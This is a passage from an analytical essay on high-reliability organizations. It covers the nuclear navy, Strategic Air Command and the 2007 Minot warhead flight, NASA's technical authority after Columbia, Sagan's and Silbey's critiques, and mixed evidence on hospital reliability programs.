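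Conservative design surely helped. Radiation levels at Mark I were well below the designers' calculations because they had allowed a generous margin. Rickover's experience with conventional submarines convinced him that a second reactor could be worth its cost for the extra safety. Early in Mark I's testing, the instruments caused most automatic shutdowns, rather than real faults. Engineers later cut the number of circuits that could trigger a shutdown by three quarters, which probably made the remaining alarms easier to take seriously.

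Money also helped the nuclear navy build its subculture. Rickover was willing to rip out finished equipment if he merely suspected a fault, which few firms could afford to do often. Training operators on real reactors is also expensive. *Nuclear Power Training Unit Ballston Spa Conducts Change of Command* (Rabbipal, 2026) reports that one training site in New York had recently resumed teaching students after seven and a half years, once workers had overhauled and refueled its prototype reactor.

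The Navy also had unusual control over its workforce. It could order officers to attend an interview they had not volunteered for, and the interviewers tried to screen out people who might leave for better-paid civilian jobs. Officers could not resign during their term of service just because the work became unpleasant. At the New York site, Admiral William Houston, the program's director in 2026, praised the outgoing commander's long connection with civilians who had trained him and still worked there. A company cannot build up this kind of experience if its engineers leave every two or three years, however carefully it selects them.

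These advantages are hard to separate from the culture, which affected how people used them. A large budget can pay to replace suspect piping, but only if somebody is willing to condemn the piping. The clearest evidence that resources were not enough comes from the Navy itself. Thresher had a rich parent institution and a disciplined crew, yet the shipyard stopped testing the submarine's joints. The loss of Scorpion is still unexplained, but Oliver blames a battery explosion during a charge. If he is right, both losses began outside the part of the submarine that Rickover controlled. But two accidents are a very small sample, and pipes and batteries fail differently from reactors.

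The program's record since Rickover left in 1982 suggests that it did not depend on him. Later directors kept his training and standards, but they also kept the conservative designs and the budget, so the record does not show which of these mattered most. A comparison with the Soviet Navy does not separate these factors either. The Soviet Navy had several fatal reactor accidents, including one on the submarine K-19 in 1961. Many of its sailors were conscripts, who were even less free to leave than American sailors, so a captive workforce is clearly not enough to prevent accidents. But its early designs were also rushed, and a better safety culture might not have made up for that.

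## How reliability subcultures and parent institutions collide

Groups that put avoiding failure first often come into conflict with the institutions that pay for them, even when everyone involved is competent and means well. Managers in the parent institution see what the group costs every month, but they cannot see the accidents it prevents. The same behavior can therefore look very different from inside and outside the group:

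| What the group does | Its reason | What outside managers may see |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps spare staff, time and equipment | To cope when something goes wrong | Waste, in any year when nothing does |
| Refuses to meet a deadline | Nobody has shown that the work is safe | Delay |
| Promotes people by its own standards | To keep scarce expertise | Favoritism |
| Checks other departments' claims for itself | Honest people make mistakes | Disloyalty |

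After enough quiet years, someone in the parent institution acts on this view. They may absorb the group into a larger department with other goals, deny it money and good people, or leave it in place and overrule its objections. The group can rarely prevent this alone, because it has often annoyed the managers who would have to defend it. Rickover's office survived largely because Congress and a second agency protected it from the Navy.

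### Operators, engineers and executives

The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein thought such conflicts came from people's occupations more than from their personalities. His 1996 article *Three Cultures of Management*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes three cultures that exist in every organization. Operators do the work, learn that events will depart from the rulebook, and rely on trust and teamwork to cope. Engineers, by which Schein meant anyone who designs the technology, prefer solutions that run without people, because people make mistakes. Executives answer to boards and investors. They have to manage from a distance through budgets and reports, and they gradually come to see staff as a cost.

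One of his examples is a team designing a new car. Its members learned to report design problems as soon as they found them, instead of waiting until they had solutions. This saved work, because a heavier chassis might need different tires, which might make the car noisier. But the sudden increase in reported problems convinced senior managers that the team was "out of control". The team finished well ahead of schedule and at lower cost. The managers credited themselves with restoring order, disbanded the team and encouraged several of its members to retire early. An organization that asks for near-miss reports can easily make the same mistake of treating more reports as a sign of lost control.

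Schein also draws on John Carroll and Constance Perin's research at nuclear plants. The operators understood how the plant's systems depended on each other, but managers one or two levels above saw separate technical and financial issues. The operators' plans for improvement often required money for training or redesign, and sometimes required bending formal rules. Engineers looked for standard technical fixes, executives focused on the cost, and often nothing changed.

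Executives and engineers take many of their standards from peers in other organizations, so if one executive learns to think like an operator, the next will probably undo any changes that executive made. This is a good reason to write a group's protections into law, as Congress did for Rickover's successors, rather than rely on a sympathetic boss.

Schein's remedy was dialogue between the three cultures, each of which he considered valid. Dialogue should help when people misunderstand each other, but a shipyard manager who understands why an inspector wants another forty hours may still earn a bonus for delivering on time. Schein's categories also fit the best-known cases loosely. Rickover's staff were engineers, and so were the people at Thiokol who argued against launching Challenger. A reliability subculture can apparently form in any of the three groups, and it runs into trouble when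 someone with other priorities controls its budget or decisions.

### The end of Strategic Air Command

Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War. For much of that time it needed no outside protection, because its own officers dominated the parent institution. Bomber officers ran the Air Force from its early years until the mid-1980s, according to *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), a report by the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management. Fighter pilots then took over the senior posts, and SAC had no second agency like Rickover's to protect it.

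The 1991 Gulf War made SAC look out of date. Its commander admitted that it had not been ready, culturally or logistically, for a conventional war of that size. In 1992, with the Soviet Union gone, the Air Force dissolved SAC. Its bombers joined the fighters in a new Air Combat Command, and its missiles eventually went to Air Force Space Command. Bomber crews flew 12 training missions each in 1992, ten of them for nuclear war. By 2006, crews commonly arrived at their units certified only for conventional weapons.

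In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a B-52, and its crew flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Nobody noticed until after the plane had landed. People should have caught the mistake when they accounted for, issued and loaded the missiles, and again when they verified the load. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the systemic causes and made 16 recommendations that December. It then emerged that in 2006 the Air Force had sent Taiwan four sensitive nuclear missile parts instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered. The Air Force did not get the parts back until March 2008. Arms Control Today reports that the Air Force's top military and civilian leaders lost their jobs, and that Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked a predecessor, James Schlesinger, to lead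 a task force.

The Schlesinger task force found that nuclear work had ended up in organizations that mainly did other things. Conventional operations took priority, lower-ranking people handled nuclear matters from day to day, and no single command argued for the nuclear budget. The work also lost prestige. Between 2000 and 2007, promotion rates for bomber navigators with nuclear experience were 4 to 14 percent below the Air Force average. Promotion boards could see overseas deployments but gave no similar credit for staying behind to look after nuclear weapons, so ambitious officers had good reason to avoid the job.

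Inspections had weakened too. SAC's inspectors used to arrive with less than an hour's warning, but by 2008 units got 72 hours' notice of even a "no-notice" inspection. Inspectors' average experience in nuclear jobs fell from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 in 2007. From 1988 to 1991, SAC's last four full years, units across the Air Force passed 126 of 149 nuclear safety inspections, or 85 percent. In fiscal years 2006 and 2007, they passed all 18. The second of those years ended a month after the flight from Minot. At the old pass rate, the chance of 18 passes in a row would have been about 5 percent. The units may have improved, but given what happened at Minot, it is more likely that the inspections had become easier to pass.

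The task force says most of these changes "seemed unremarkable at the time". In 1995, the government closed the logistics center that looked after the Air Force's nuclear equipment. About 12,000 nuclear-related items then went into the ordinary supply system, including the kind of part that later went to Taiwan. This looks a lot like the drift Rasmussen described. The task force also thought vigilance had worn down over the long uneventful periods that successful deterrence produces.

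### Whether the reorganization caused the decline

The effects of dissolving SAC are hard to separate from those of the Cold War ending, because the two happened at almost the same time. Spending on strategic forces fell by roughly 65 percent after inflation between 1990 and 2007, so SAC would probably have lost money, status and ambitious recruits even if it had survived. While the United States cut its deployed warheads by about three quarters, the number of types of nuclear delivery system in the Air Force fell by only 35 percent, so fewer people had to maintain a range of equipment that had not shrunk in proportion.

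The Navy also lost its main enemy, but it kept its missile submarines under much the same organization. In its second report, the Schlesinger task force judged that the Navy had maintained its commitment to nuclear weapons better than the Air Force had, though the Navy's commitment had also weakened somewhat. This suggests that organization mattered, but the comparison is rough. Missile submarines have almost no non-nuclear role, while B-52s can also drop conventional bombs, which the Air Force needed for the two wars it was fighting in 2007.

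The task force also had a motive to blame accidents on a lack of attention to nuclear weapons, because it wanted them to get more attention. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* argues that the task force's report went from fixing the failures to promoting nuclear weapons, partly because Gates had also asked the task force to bolster understanding of the US deterrent. The report's figures on inspections and training are still useful, since they do not depend on how many nuclear weapons the country should have.

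SAC's own bombers crashed with hydrogen bombs aboard in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, whereas nobody was hurt in the flight from Minot. But SAC kept armed bombers in the air around the clock in those years, which gave it many more chances to crash. A fair comparison would need the number of handling errors per thousand weapons moved, before and after 1992.

The task force advised against re-creating SAC but wanted a single command to take charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* reported the plan, among 33 recommendations, under the heading "Son of SAC". The task force had proposed converting Space Command, but the Air Force instead created a new Global Strike Command in 2009 and gave it the nuclear bombers and missiles.

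In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that missile-launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. It later removed nine officers from leadership posts and disciplined dozens of others. The pass mark was 90 percent, but Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said officers felt they had to score 100 because commanders used the results to decide promotions. By then, the missile crews had belonged to a dedicated nuclear command for four years, and its strict standards had given them a reason to hide what they did not know. Dissolving Strategic Air Command probably sped up the decline, but creating a new command for the same weapons was not enough to reverse it.

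### Columbia and the independent technical authority

NASA kept the groups that worried about the space shuttle, but its managers could overrule them. When Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military telescopes or satellites, and the managers running the mission turned them down. Foam had hit shuttles many times before without causing a disaster. This time it had made a hole, and on February 1 the shuttle broke apart on its way home, killing all seven people aboard.

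The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that engineers had been left to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. NASA was under pressure to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004. The safety staff who might have backed the engineers got much of their funding from the programs they were supposed to check.

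The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with two Navy programs, Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE. In both programs, the people who set technical requirements do not run the schedule or the budget, and managers must ask them for any exception. The board also admired how Naval Reactors' managers sought out minority opinions. Naval Reactors had even taught thousands of its people about the Challenger accident. NASA had been studying SUBSAFE since 2002 and had finished its first report on the program only weeks before Columbia's last launch, so learning about the Navy's practices was evidently easier than adopting them.

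The board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, a unit that can set or enforce safety requirements and does not answer to the managers responsible for schedule and cost. Only this authority could waive a technical standard. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, which was especially important because before both accidents people had gradually come to treat a warning sign as normal. It would verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

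NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists called technical warrant holders. In 2005, Nancy Leveson's group at MIT built a computer simulation of how the arrangement might develop. In some runs, the new authority never gained enough credibility to be effective. In the successful runs, it worked well for years and then slowly weakened, as people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved staff and money elsewhere. These results depend on the group's assumptions, but SUBSAFE had gone through a similar decline by the 1980s.

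A new administrator, Michael Griffin, changed the system in 2006. Technical authority now passes from headquarters through the directors of NASA's field centers to the centers' engineers, with separate lines for engineering, safety and health. Program managers need these authorities' formal agreement before accepting a serious safety risk, and disputes can go up to the administrator. This system has the advantage of keeping the engineers close to the hardware. But the board had wanted an authority with no stake in cost or schedule, and center directors depend on programs for work.

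NASA's handling of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024 was an encouraging but imperfect test. Some of the capsule's thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts to the space station. Boeing maintained that Starliner could bring them home safely, but NASA disagreed and sent it back empty. Officials said they had Challenger and Columbia in mind. The capsule landed without trouble, but one safe landing is weak evidence that the risk had been acceptable. NASA chose caution even though this would embarrass a major contractor. However, it had another company's spacecraft available to bring the astronauts home. It had also launched them on Starliner despite thruster failures on an earlier flight and a known helium leak.

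Outside experts on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel review NASA's decisions and report to Congress. The whole panel resigned in 2003 after critics said it had too little influence, and NASA appointed a new one. In its annual report for 2014, the new panel complained that the program overseeing Starliner and its rival had not shared enough information for the panel to judge how safe the two spacecraft would be. It also urged NASA to have a clearly accountable person formally accept each major risk.

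Technical authority can also weaken without anyone abolishing it. In July 2025, NASA said that nearly 4,000 employees, about a fifth of its staff, had agreed to leave under plans to shrink the federal workforce. An independent authority needs experienced engineers whose salaries don't come from program budgets, and NASA could easily lose them in cuts made for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Whether NASA should have been an HRO at all

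In *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* (2008), the political scientists Arjen Boin and Paul Schulman argued that the Columbia board had misread the research on high-reliability organizations (HROs). They wrote that NASA's human spaceflight program had never been an HRO and never could be. The staff of a nuclear plant know its technology thoroughly, run it under conditions they have defined in advance, and can shut it down if it strays outside them. The public would rather lose the electricity than have a meltdown. NASA's job was to do things that nobody had done before, so it would never have flown if it had waited until it understood every risk.

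Boin and Schulman preferred to call NASA a "reliability-seeking" organization, the term Rochlin had wanted to use for the Berkeley cases. They thought investigators should ask how carefully such an organization weighs safety against its other goals.

They argue persuasively that the HRO label did not fit NASA. The shuttle flew only a few times a year, and NASA had won political support by promising frequent, affordable flights, so it had neither an aircraft carrier's constant practice nor an air traffic control center's freedom to slow traffic. But their argument weakens the board's main recommendation much less, because an organization that has to accept risks it does not fully understand has a greater need for someone independent to decide which ones are acceptable. NASA could also have asked the military for a photograph without becoming an HRO.

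### The case against strong subcultures

Scott Sagan's 1993 book, *The Limits of Safety*, is the most serious challenge to the idea that a strong subculture makes dangerous work safe. The US Strategic Air Command had strict discipline, intensive training and layers of backup, and it had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. But Sagan obtained its records through freedom-of-information requests and found a series of near misses.

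The sociologist Susan Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, US warning radars were set up to detect missiles from the Soviet Union, so they could not see a launch from Cuba. The military also sent up planes in which a single pilot could have set off a nuclear weapon, although its safety rules relied on at least two people having to agree. Sagan describes how the military hurriedly turned other radars toward Cuba. On October 28, operators at one of them, in New Jersey, mistakenly reported that a missile was on its way to Florida, because somebody had been running a training tape of an attack from Cuba just as a satellite came into view.

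The 1968 crash in Greenland troubled Sagan more. As a backup to its early-warning radar at Thule, SAC kept an armed bomber circling overhead. If the base fell silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had merely failed. On January 21, that bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in all four of its hydrogen bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris. If there had also been a nuclear explosion, commanders might well have taken it for the start of a Soviet attack, so the backup nearly caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent. Silbey notes that planners had imagined at least ten ways one failure might lead to an accidental detonation, and none resembled this crash.

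Sagan argued that SAC learned little from such events, partly because of the qualities that admirers of strong cultures praise. People who train together in isolation become loyal to each other and to the group's reputation, which gives them reasons to hide errors and ignore outside advice. Rivalry between military units and fear of publicity also kept information from spreading. Sagan thought that this degree of discipline and isolation conflicted with democratic control, because voters and their representatives cannot oversee what they don't know about. The matter of Rickover's gifts suggests that a subculture able to resist a careless parent institution can also resist legitimate criticism.

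Leveson and colleagues point out that Sagan's evidence could mean either that the country was very lucky or that its defenses were robust enough to stop every near miss from becoming a disaster. The Greenland crash fits both readings. Nobody had foreseen how it would happen, but engineers had designed the bombs to survive a crash without a nuclear explosion, and the design worked. The accident record alone cannot show which reading is right. The crashes in Spain and Greenland involved eight hydrogen bombs. Even if each bomb counts as an independent test, eight tests without a nuclear explosion rule out only a risk above about 31 percent per bomb, at 95 percent confidence. Confidence in the bombs therefore has to rest mainly on engineering tests. Sagan's evidence about secrecy and poor learning is stronger because it does not depend on guessing how close any accident came to catastrophe.

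### What talk of "safety culture" leaves out

Silbey objects to how people use the phrase "safety culture". She found it in more than 2,250 articles from 2000 to 2007, compared with 570 in the previous decade and none before 1980. She says most writers who promote it hardly mention power, conflict or inequality. They assume that managers and workers have the same interest in safety, and often end up asking the people with the least authority to change their attitudes.

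Her main example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had believed its plants were becoming safer because the individual injuries it tracked, such as slips and falls, were declining. After the accident, BP named tired workers as a root cause. An independent panel said they were tired because managers relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. The panel's report criticized managers while using the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages, so the phrase does not always divert attention from management.

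Silbey suspects that the phrase "safety culture" became popular because governments had weakened older protections, though she claims only that the two trends go together. Regulators, unions, courts and insurers had once given companies strong financial reasons to prevent accidents, and talk of culture put more responsibility back on individuals. Her own history makes the link look weaker, since two of the earliest official uses of the phrase came from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Commission placed the duty on plant management. The number of articles on almost every subject also grew in those years, so the phrase's spread may partly reflect growth in publishing.

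Silbey's argument about power is more convincing. She says low-ranking workers often know about a hazard but cannot persuade anyone above them, and that they have lost influence as unions have declined and companies have contracted out more work. A contractor whom the company can replace the next day is much less able to use a right to stop work than a sailor on a flight deck. Silbey therefore thinks competing centers of power can make technology safer, and the history of the nuclear navy supports this view.

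### Outside watchers

Todd La Porte and his colleagues replied to Sagan that reliable organizations are open to outside scrutiny. La Porte argued in the 1990s that they need knowledgeable, persistent outsiders, such as regulators, legislators and public critics, with enough access to notice when standards slip. On this view, SAC's secrecy kept out the scrutiny that reliable organizations need.

Silbey is skeptical of this reply. She says that early accounts of HROs described a closed system, shielded from outside pressure, while later ones counted regulation and public opinion among the causes of reliability. A theory that changes in this way is hard to refute. But the later version may still be better, and it fits the cases in this section fairly well. SAC had few informed outsiders watching it and learned little from its near misses. Air traffic controllers work in view of pilots and airlines,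 who have good reason to complain about a lapse.

Watchers also need the power to make someone act. The Schlesinger task force notes that reports from many authoritative sources, including the Air Force itself, had warned for 15 years that the nuclear mission was being neglected, with little result. Even though the task force had the defense secretary's backing, no Air Force leader told it that the Air Force had recently mishandled missile code components, and it learned about the incident from the press.

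Outsiders can also create the pressure. Congress protected Rickover, but before Columbia was lost, Congress and the White House had pressed NASA to control the space station's costs and meet its deadlines. A safety group that seeks outside protection needs allies who will still support it when its objections delay something they want.

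## What happened when other organizations adopted the practices

Organizations that adopt high-reliability practices usually get more reports of problems and slightly better staff survey scores, but there is much less evidence that fewer people get hurt. The practices also spread poorly inside organizations that already had a good example of their own, such as the US Navy and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E).

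### Surface ships and submarines in the same Navy

The Navy's surface fleet had three collisions and one grounding in 2017, according to the U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Surface Force commander directing the future of the Surface Fleet* (2018), even though it should have found the submarine service's practices easy to copy. Both answered to the same leaders, and the Navy had run SUBSAFE for more than fifty years. In June, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with the merchant ship ACX Crystal off Japan, and on August 21 another destroyer, USS John S. McCain, collided with the Alnic MC near Singapore. Those two collisions killed 17 sailors. The other two accidents were less serious.

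The Navy had Admiral Phil Davidson, the commander of its Fleet Forces, examine the whole surface fleet, and it published his *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) that November. According to Professional Mariner's *Navy review finds weakness in surface fleet manning, training*, the reviewers found that pressure to meet operational demands had led commanders to rationalize declining standards over a long period. Air Force Times' *Navy finds deep-rooted failures led to fatal collisions* reports that both the 7th Fleet's headquarters in Japan and the ships' captains had let training slip. Paradies (2017) quotes a passage saying that the risks built up "insidiously" until people could no longer see that their methods for checking readiness had stopped working. This resembles the drift that Rasmussen described, except that the checks had deteriorated as well.

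The reviewers also recommended that ships report near misses to share lessons across the surface force, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Releases Fleetwide Readiness Review*. American airline pilots had been reporting their near misses to NASA for decades by then.

Davidson's team and several commentators held up the submarine service as an example to follow. *Submarine Force Has Issues Too* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2018) warned submariners not to be smug, because they had recently had several incidents that killed nobody and drew little attention. In one, in October 2012, the submarine USS Montpelier collided with the cruiser USS San Jacinto. Whether a collision kills anyone depends partly on luck, so the submarine and surface fleets may have differed less in safety than their death tolls suggest.

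The surface fleet could copy the submariners' habits but did not have their protections, such as SUBSAFE's power to withhold certification. This explains the fleet's decline better than ignorance of the submariners' methods does, since the admiral who led the Navy in 2017 had himself trained in the nuclear program, as Paradies points out. The findings suggest that nobody had power comparable to SUBSAFE's to keep an unready destroyer in port, or that whoever had it did not use it. The destroyers' crews also failed at basic seamanship, which confusing steering controls made harder on the McCain. Copying SUBSAFE exactly would have done little to prevent those failures, because the strictest submarine programs cover reactors and flooding.

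### Pacific Gas and Electric

PG&E's electrical grid and its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant were among the original Berkeley cases. In September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. In November 2018, a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission line and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85.

Karlene Roberts told Luce (2019), in *The Opposite of Complacent*, that before the San Bruno explosion PG&E did not know well enough where its pipes were or what condition they were in. She said people inside the company had not coordinated on the problem, and the company had never planned for such an accident with the California Highway Patrol. When the pipe exploded at rush hour, police and fire engines could not get through quickly. Her co-editor Rangaraj Ramanujam added that even companies that know the high-reliability principles may put profits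 and speed first.

Roberts's account is better at explaining what the gas business lacked than why the nuclear plant had it. Part of the reason is probably that federal regulators could shut the plant down and that its operators worked at one site and watched their equipment constantly. A gas network covers a huge area, and a buried pipe can deteriorate for decades without anyone seeing it. Ramanujam's remark that "reliability is highly local" fits this difference.

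The Camp Fire is harder to blame on practices failing to spread between departments, because it began on the electrical grid, which the researchers had studied. But keeping power flowing from minute to minute is a different job from replacing worn parts on remote lines. A company can have excellent operators and still put off maintenance, particularly if the operators do not control the maintenance budget. The grid department may also have been more careful in the 1980s than it was thirty years later.

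Regulators can require a company to adopt good practices, but the companies that most need them may gain the least. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced new safety reviews at nuclear plants, and *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (Marcus, 1988) compared how the plants responded. Plants with relatively poor safety records tended to follow the new rules by rote, and their records stayed poor, while plants with stronger records tended to keep more control over how they made the changes, and theirs stayed strong. The autonomy may have helped, or the better-run plants may simply have been better able to insist on it.

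### Why hospitals are different

The largest attempt to copy HROs has been in health care. John Carroll, who had studied nuclear plants, and Jenny Rudolph explained some of the difficulties in *Design of high reliability organizations in health care* (2006). Safety competes with goals whose results managers can measure precisely and immediately. Hospital staff must also handle both constant routine interruptions and occasional problems nobody has seen before, and the skills for one may interfere with the other. The people who argue for safety are often regulators or unfamiliar specialists, and staff may see them as getting in the way of the real work.

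Carroll and Rudolph describe organizations moving from local autonomy, where each professional decides how to work, to formal controls, then to open inquiry, and finally to a deep understanding of how the organization behaves. A warship already has formal controls, but a hospital has to introduce them among senior doctors who are used to deciding for themselves.

On an aircraft carrier, "deference to expertise" moves authority from rank to knowledge. Senior doctors have both, so people in a hospital can easily take the principle as a reason to defer to them even more. It helps only if the surgeon also defers to a pharmacist about a dose, or to a nurse who has watched the patient all night. The organizational scholar Christopher Myers says in the Academy of Management's *Want to Improve Hospitals?* that people have long treated health care as "an individual sport". He gives the example of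 a nurse who sees a patient getting worse but hesitates to wake the surgeon.

Patients also vary far more than aircraft do. A carrier's crew lands the same few types of jet thousands of times, while two patients with the same diagnosis may have different allergies, medicines and other illnesses. When an aircraft goes into the sea, everyone knows that something went wrong, but some patients will die however good their care is, so hospital staff may honestly disagree about whether a death means that something went wrong.

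*High-Reliability Health Care* (2013), by Mark Chassin and Jerod Loeb, describes how hospitals come to accept frequent harm. It cites an estimate that 99,000 Americans a year die with infections they caught in hospital, while staff clean their hands only about 40 percent of the times they should. These deaths happen one at a time across thousands of hospitals, so they never look like a disaster. Other errors are too rare for any one surgeon to worry about. Surgeons in the United States may operate on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body 50 times a week, but most will go years without doing so. Hospitals therefore have to make staff wary of rare errors and stop them from treating common ones as normal.

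Staying wary is hard in a hospital, where machines can sound several hundred alarms per patient per day. Chassin and Loeb report that perhaps 85 to 99 percent of these alarms do not indicate danger. Staff respond by turning the alarms down, changing their settings or ignoring them. A voluntary reporting program recorded 98 alarm-related events between 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of them ended in death.

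### The Joint Commission's program

Chassin and Loeb worked for the Joint Commission, which accredits or certifies more than 20,000 American health care organizations. They concluded that a typical hospital was so far from high reliability that it could not adopt the practices all at once. If every employee suddenly started reporting every error and unsafe condition, managers would receive far more reports than they could act on. People stop reporting when nothing happens afterward, so a sudden surge in reports could lead employees to stop reporting.

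Chassin and Loeb proposed gradual change in three areas with 14 components. Six components concern leadership, including the board, the chief executive and the doctors. Five concern safety culture, such as trust and fair discipline, and three concern methods for improving routine work. Each component has four stages: beginning, developing, advancing and approaching high reliability. A board at the first stage focuses almost entirely on complying with regulations, while a board at the last commits itself to zero harm in all clinical services. Chassin and Loeb left out a fifth stage for hospitals that had achieved high reliability because they knew of none.

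Their early results came from groups of hospitals that worked on one problem at a time. In eight hospitals, the share of occasions on which staff cleaned their hands rose from 47.5 to 81 percent. In ten organizations, the share of handoffs that left out necessary information fell from 41 to 18 percent. In seven hospitals, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 15.8 to 10.7 percent of cases.

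None of these projects had a comparison group. Hospitals tend to join a project when they are doing badly, so some would probably have improved anyway, and people clean their hands more when they know someone is checking. Only the infection figures measure harm to patients. The methods also came mainly from manufacturing, because Chassin and Loeb found that research on HROs offered little help with routines that fail half the time. Even if the gains are real, they are little evidence of whether Weick and Sutcliffe's five processes work.

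Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, tested whether hospitals at a later stage of the framework had less harm. They invited 95 children's hospitals and had usable data from 25. Neither the overall score (odds ratio 0.91, 95 percent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05) nor the leadership score had a statistically significant link with serious harm, but a higher safety-culture score was significantly linked with less of it (0.63, from 0.42 to 0.95). This is mildly encouraging, but hospitals with less harm may find it easier to build trust. The researchers also tested four scores, and if those tests were independent, there would be a 19 percent chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

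### The Veterans Health Administration

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, has made the largest attempt. It tried out a program at one hospital, the Truman VA Medical Center, from 2016 to 2018. Leaders walked around the wards every day, staff held a monthly safety forum, and each unit ran its own improvement projects. The program also included annual simulations and surveys, and training in fair treatment after errors.

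*A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (Sculli, Pendley-Louis and colleagues, 2022) compared Truman with the whole VHA. Truman's safety culture and reporting improved more, but its rate of serious safety events did not change significantly. Mortality and complications, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell relative to the rest of the VHA. This is one of the better results in the field, though the improvement began immediately, before the program had much time to change anyone's habits. Other changes at the hospital, or a run of unusually bad results beforehand, could have produced the same pattern, and these explanations are hard to rule out with only one hospital.

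The VHA then extended the program to everyone. Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework*, followed 139 facilities from 2019 to 2023. Eighteen began in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 67 in 2021, with training, coaching for leaders and assessments of each site. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, report the detailed comparison between the first 18 and the other 121:

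| Measure | First 18 facilities | Other 121 facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork score | Up 4.87 | Up 4.41 |
| Openness about errors | Up 4.95 | Up 3.25 |
| Fair treatment after errors | Up 0.32 | Down 0.60 |
| Reported adverse events | Slight increase | Decrease |
| Serious safety events | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Teamwork scores rose by 4.87 points at the first 18 facilities and by about nine-tenths as much at the others. Without the others for comparison, someone might have credited the program with the whole gain.

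The increase in adverse events could reflect more reporting, which the program was supposed to encourage. Suppose a hospital has 100 adverse events a year and staff report half of them. If the program cuts the events to 80 and staff report 70 percent, reports rise from 50 to 56 even though there is less harm. The VHA's figures therefore don't show whether safety improved, stayed the same, or got worse.

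The lack of a difference in serious events is also weaker evidence against the program than it seems. These events are rare, and the 121 other facilities began the same program within two years, so any benefit to them would have narrowed the gap. The pandemic also disrupted hospitals for much of this period.

Recent studies of the VHA's staff are no more conclusive. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation*, looked at staff injuries from lifting and moving patients in 124 facilities. Facilities that had been in the program longer scored higher on a survey of how well established it was, but they did not have fewer injuries. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a reduction of about 13 percent. It gives 2021 and 2022 as the starting years for the later groups, a year later than Sawyer and colleagues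 do, so it is uncertain how long some facilities have been in the program.

Axon and Ward (2026), in *Implementation of High Reliability Organization Principles in a Nationally Integrated Healthcare System*, analyzed records on 723,290 employees at 125 medical centers. Staff turnover had been rising by about half a percentage point a year, and after the program began it fell by about the same amount. For an average center with 3,056 employees, this meant 16 fewer departures a year. Axon and Ward describe the change as modest and temporary and accept that other factors may have contributed.

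### The best evidence in favor

The most impressive results come from 32 American children's hospitals, which Lyren and colleagues followed from 2012 to 2015 as the hospitals trained staff in high-reliability principles. According to a 2026 review by Morales and colleagues, serious safety events fell by 32 percent, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days. Eight of nine common harms, such as infections and falls, fell by 9 to 71 percent. The ninth, blood clots in the veins, did not change significantly.

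Improvements across so many hospitals and kinds of harm are unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less clear that the high-reliability training caused them. The hospitals had joined a program aimed at these same harms, and many other hospitals were trying to reduce them as part of a national movement that began around 2000. Without a comparison with similar hospitals outside the group, nobody can say how much of the 32 percent improvement would have happened anyway.

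The studies that measured serious harm look less encouraging side by side:

| Hospitals | Comparison | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 32 children's hospitals | The same hospitals before the program | Fell by 32 percent |
| 25 children's hospitals | Hospitals with lower overall scores | No significant difference |
| One VHA hospital | The whole VHA | Serious events unchanged, mortality fell |
| 139 VHA facilities | First 18 against later starters | No significant difference |

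Systematic reviews make the evidence sound stronger than it is. For their 2026 review, Morales and colleagues searched three databases, found 3,305 records, and included 11 studies. They concluded that the practices have a positive effect on patient safety, but they did not assess the quality of the studies. Several of the 11 measured only what staff thought or said, and one covered 18 nursing teachers. The review's discussion also lists the Truman pilot among the studies in which serious events fell, but Sculli and colleagues found no significant change in that pilot. Earlier reviews included fewer studies. Veazie and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence for the VHA before its national program, found nine studies of the practices' effects, and a later review by Fricke and colleagues included only two.

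Hospitals can reasonably adopt cheap, low-risk practices, such as encouraging nurses to speak up, without waiting for perfect evidence. But Roberts herself calls high reliability "extraordinarily expensive", and a hospital that spends heavily on it may be unable to hire extra nurses, who might protect patients better.

### What hospitals copy easily and what they leave out

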